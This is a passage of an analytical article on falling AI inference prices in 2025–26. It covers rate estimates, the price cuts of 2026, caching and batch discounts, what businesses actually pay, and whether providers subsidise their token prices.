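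| Zhu | Tokens, averaged across models of equal capability | 2025–26 | 1.7x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a given score | 2024–25 | 5x to 10x |
| Arena and a16z | Tokens, over three years or more | 2021–26 | 7x to 10x |
| Roodman | Reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks | 2023–26 | 13x |
| Gil, Altman and Anand | Tokens, over eighteen months or less | 2023–25 | 39x to 80x |
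| Epoch AI | Tokens, at fixed scores on six benchmarks | 2021–25 | 9x to 900x, median 50x |
| WeirdML analysis | Coding tasks at a fixed accuracy | 2023–25 | 64x |

The long-run list-price charts agree well with the studies that count tokens. Arena's 7x a year is within Gundlach and colleagues' range, and a16z's 10x is at the top of it. Some of this agreement may be coincidence, since Arena measures quality by users' votes, while the cost studies use tests with right answers.

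The claims of 39x to 80x a year are consistent with the WeirdML result and with Roodman and Bye's rate for new scores. They are plausible for the first year or so after a model reaches a new level, but not for a level as old as GPT-4's. Roodman and Bye's rate of 4.7x a year for two-year-old scores is a better guide to GPT-4-level prices, though Arena's figures since mid-2024 suggest an even slower fall.

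## What list prices leave out

Buyers often pay much less than the list price, because providers give discounts and charge little for text they have already processed. List prices also differ from the serving cost, which is what the provider spends to run the model. Outsiders rarely see that figure.

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (30 July 2026) shows how loosely these amounts are connected. The company cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest current model, from $1 for input and $6 for output to $0.20 and $1.20. Luna's price on a chart therefore drops fivefold, though the model did not become more capable. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, had rewritten some of the code that runs on its chips, which helped reduce serving costs by 20%, but Sol's own price did not change.

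If Luna's serving cost also fell by 20%, it quadrupled as a share of the price. The new price would then cover the serving cost only if that cost had been at most a quarter of the old price. OpenAI may have made other savings, since it credited the cuts to years of improvements, but it did not publish Luna's serving cost.

The price cut has a large effect on any measured rate of decline. OpenAI estimated that Luna could match the best models of a year earlier at about 6 cents on the dollar per task, a fall of roughly 17x in a year. At Luna's old price, the figure would have been 30 cents, a fall of 3.3x. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* quotes a similar comparison of token prices: Luna at its highest effort setting matched the score of GPT-5.4, a flagship from March, at about a thirteenth of the price. The new model accounts for a factor of 2.5 of that difference,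 and the price cut accounts for a further factor of five.

### The price cuts of 2026

Price cuts often come months after a launch, but this one took three weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). More followed. The blogger Max Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, put together a timeline, from which these are the main changes. Prices are for input, output and cached input:

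| Date | Change | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna cut | $1 / $6 / $0.10 | $0.20 / $1.20 / $0.02 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol cut for three months | $5 / $30 / $0.50 | $4 / $20 / $0.40 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 / $1 | $10 / $50 / $0.25 |
| 22 September | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | $4 / $20 / $0.40 | $2 / $10 / $0.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 / $0.02 | $0.10 / $0.50 / $0.01 |
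| 22 September | Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | $5 / $25 / $0.50 | $4 / $20 / $0.20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 / $0.20 | $2 / $10 / $0.10 |

Only the first two rows are price cuts to an existing model. In the others, a company released a successor at a lower price, and the successor was not always a clear improvement. Woolf calls GPT-6 Sol a dud, and OpenAI replaced it within a week.

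Woolf reads the sequence as tit for tat between the two companies, but he doubts that their rivalry alone could explain a cut of 80%. He points out that developers can easily switch, since many coding tools let them change models with a single setting and several other companies sell good enough substitutes. Some of these have open weights and are very cheap. DeepSeek V4 Flash came out in April at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output, when OpenAI had no small model to match it. On OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro without the July cut.

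Lower costs also played some part. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing power to run than Opus 5 and that its price reflects this.

Few American businesses have switched to open models. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, a September letter from Ramp, whose software handles business spending, found that only 6.4% of Ramp's customers that pay for AI use open models. Woolf's explanation could still be right, since OpenAI may have cut its prices to stop customers from leaving.

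A lower list price does not always mean a smaller bill. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10, a third less than Sonnet 4.6, and later made this introductory price permanent. But the new model splits text into more tokens. When Willison counted them, an English document took 1.42 times as many tokens as before, a Python file 1.27 times and a Chinese document 1.01 times. The English document therefore costs only about 5% less to send, and the Chinese document almost a third less.

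Introductory prices cause another problem for fixed-capability charts. Google priced Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at $2 and $10 until the end of November and scheduled both to double on 1 December. A chart that keeps only record lows cannot show this rise, so the lower price stays on it even if nobody can buy the model at that price any more.

### Cached text and batch jobs

Without caching, a model processes the whole prompt every time it answers, even if most of it is the same as last time. Caching lets the provider store the processed text and reuse it. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a customer pays 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, or twice the normal price to store it for an hour. Each reuse costs a tenth of the normal input price on most models, a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Fable 5.2.

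Customers who can wait get a further discount. Anthropic and OpenAI both take 50% off for batch jobs, which the provider runs when it has capacity. OpenAI's price page, *Flagship models*, also lists discounts of 30% for some background requests that can take up to two hours and 40% for those that can take up to eight. However, OpenAI's "Ultrafast" service currently costs three times the standard price for GPT-6.2 Astra.

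Suppose a lawyer asks Claude Opus 5.5 fifty questions about a contract of 100,000 tokens, and each answer is 1,000 tokens long. The questions themselves are short enough to ignore. Opus 5.5 costs $4 for input and $20 for output. Without caching, the bill is:

- Input: 50 × 100,000 tokens at $4 per million = $20.00
- Output: 50 × 1,000 tokens at $20 per million = $1.00
- Total: $21.00

If all the questions arrive within an hour, the lawyer can store the contract once and reuse it 49 times:

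- Storing the contract: 100,000 tokens at $8 per million = $0.80
- Reusing it: 49 × 100,000 tokens at $0.20 per million = $0.98
- Output: $1.00
- Total: $2.78

Caching makes the job about 7.6 times cheaper at the same list price. The batch discount can be combined with it, which would bring the total down to $1.39 if every question still found the stored copy. The list prices of two models can also be a poor guide to the difference between their bills:

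| | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | $26.25 | $21.00 | 20% |
| One-hour cache | $4.70 | $2.78 | 41% |

Input and output prices both fell by 20%, but a customer who uses caching saves twice that.

Caching matters most for coding agents, which send the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Woolf estimates that cached text accounts for 96–99% of a coding agent's token costs. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's input and output prices but cut the cached price by 75%, which Woolf concludes reduced the cost of using the model by 70–75%.

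Both figures are probably too high. Willison published his own usage from the day Fable 5 came out: 57.6 million cached tokens, about 770,000 stored, 64,000 of ordinary input and 301,000 of output. At Fable 5's prices this usage comes to about $83, matching the total on his dashboard. Cached text was 98% of his tokens but only 69% of his bill, because output costs fifty times as much per token. Fable 5.1's prices would have cut the bill by 52%, to about $40, but a chart that blends only input and output prices would show no change between the two models.

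### What buyers pay

Companies that track business spending can see some of these savings. Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* reports that its customers paid an average of $0.72 per million tokens in April 2026. The average for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was $0.62, although its list price was $3 for input and $15 for output.

Ramp attributes the gap to caching and, in a footnote, to volume. Cached text costs $0.30 on Sonnet 4.6, so caching could explain the whole gap only if at least 88% of tokens were cached, and more once output is counted. A rate that high is plausible for coding agents. Ramp found rates above 80% where customers reuse the same material and below 20% where each request is new.

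A model with a higher list price can even have a lower average price. With Andrew Ng's weights, the list price is $5.40 for Sonnet 4.6 and $4 for GPT-4o. But Ramp's customers paid an average of $2.31 for GPT-4o, almost four times what they paid for Sonnet 4.6, perhaps because they mostly use the older model for jobs that reuse little text.

Subscriptions also widen the gap between list prices and what customers pay. In June, Willison estimated that he used about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, and he paid each company $100 a month. Meta cuts the price of Muse Spark 1.2 from $1.25 and $4.25 to $0.10 and $0.20 for customers who let it use their data to improve its products.

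Ramp also tracks the average price over time, which fell 41% from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that "the AI token is getting cheaper, fast". If Ramp calculated its April figure of $0.72 in the same way, almost all of the fall came before the summer's price cuts. Woolf reports that the cost per token also fell at Vercel, a company that routes requests to many models, and by October was 43% of its April level.

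An average like this changes whenever buyers switch models, so it does not measure the price of a fixed capability. In April, Ramp's customers paid $1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.40 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A company that split its tokens equally between them would pay an average of $0.70. If it moved to a quarter Opus and three quarters Haiku, its average would fall 21% to $0.55, although neither model got cheaper.

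Buyers' move towards cheaper models in late summer probably explains little of the 41% fall. The share of tokens going to frontier models fell from 53% in August to 45% in September, and some businesses told Ramp they had made a cheaper model the default. But in April, premium models accounted for 45.8% of tokens and 55.9% of spending, so a premium token cost only about 1.5 times as much as other tokens on average. At those prices, the drop in frontier models' share would lower the average price by about 3%. Price cuts, more caching and changes of model within each tier must account for the rest.

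Over a longer period, however, buyers shifted toward premium models, whose share of spending rose from 5.7% in June 2025 to 55.9% in April 2026. Between January 2025 and April 2026, token use among Ramp's customers grew elevenfold and spending sixfold, so the average price per token fell only about 1.6x a year. Charts that track a fixed capability show much faster falls because they hold quality constant, whereas these customers spent part of the savings on better models.

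### Whether prices are subsidised

Some of the fall in list prices could be temporary if providers sell tokens for less than they cost to serve. *The Unsustainable Economics of LLM APIs* compares the market to Uber's early days, when the company kept fares low to win customers. It attributes the large differences between providers' prices more to strategy than to cost. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), an analyst note, claims that the lowest prices are below serving cost and that private lenders are funding the gap.

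The usual reply points to companies that host open-weight models. Simian Words' *No, the LLM costs are not going up!* argues that independent hosts have no reason to sell at a loss, because they all offer the same model and customers can leave at any time. Their prices should then be close to the real cost of serving the model. The post's example is DeepSeek V3.2, at $0.27 for input and $1.10 for output, well below the price of GPT-4o, which the post describes as a weaker model.

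Hosts sometimes charge too little. Sulat's *The real cost of cheap AI inference* quotes one that underestimated how much its subscribers would use and had to raise prices "just to stay afloat". Heavy users on a subscription can cost a host more than they pay, so this case is weaker evidence about prices per token. It also suggests that a host without wealthy backers cannot keep up a subsidy for long.

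A host's price can also be well above its costs. In July, seven providers offered Kimi K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter, and most charged $3 and $15, the same as its developer, Moonshot. Moonshot's licence requires larger hosts to sign a separate agreement, so the price may include a fee to Moonshot.

The reply is weaker for closed models, because only the developer can run them and outsiders do not know how large they are. Kimi K3 offers a rough comparison. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it expensive to run, yet hosts charged less for it than OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol ($5 and $30) or Anthropic for Claude Opus 5 ($5 and $25). OpenAI and Anthropic were probably covering the cost of serving those two models, unless the models cost much more to run than K3.

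OpenAI's reported gross margin is also evidence against a general subsidy. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites press reports that the adjusted figure was about 33% in 2025, down from 40% the year before. A positive margin means that revenue exceeded the cost of serving customers, even though the company as a whole lost billions. Open-weight hosts do not have to pay for training, so their prices cannot show whether OpenAI's prices cover its training costs.

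An average margin can hide losses on individual models, and Luna is a plausible example. If Luna had earned the average margin before July, serving it would have cost 67 cents for each dollar of revenue. After a 20% saving, the same work would cost 54 cents and bring in 20 cents. So either Luna had been far more profitable than average, or its costs had fallen by much more than 20%, or OpenAI now sells it at a loss. The public figures are not enough to tell which.

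Even if subsidies end, prices probably won't rise equally for every level of capability. In *What Happens When AI Stops Being Artificially Cheap*, Miessler expects the best models to get more expensive while cheaper ones stay cheap, because they compete with open models. Anyone can keep hosting an open model that matches GPT-4, so a company that raised its price for that level would lose customers. For the best models, the evidence since the summer is mixed. Google's planned price doubling fits Miessler's forecast, but in November Anthropic and OpenAI priced Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, 20% less than the models they replaced.
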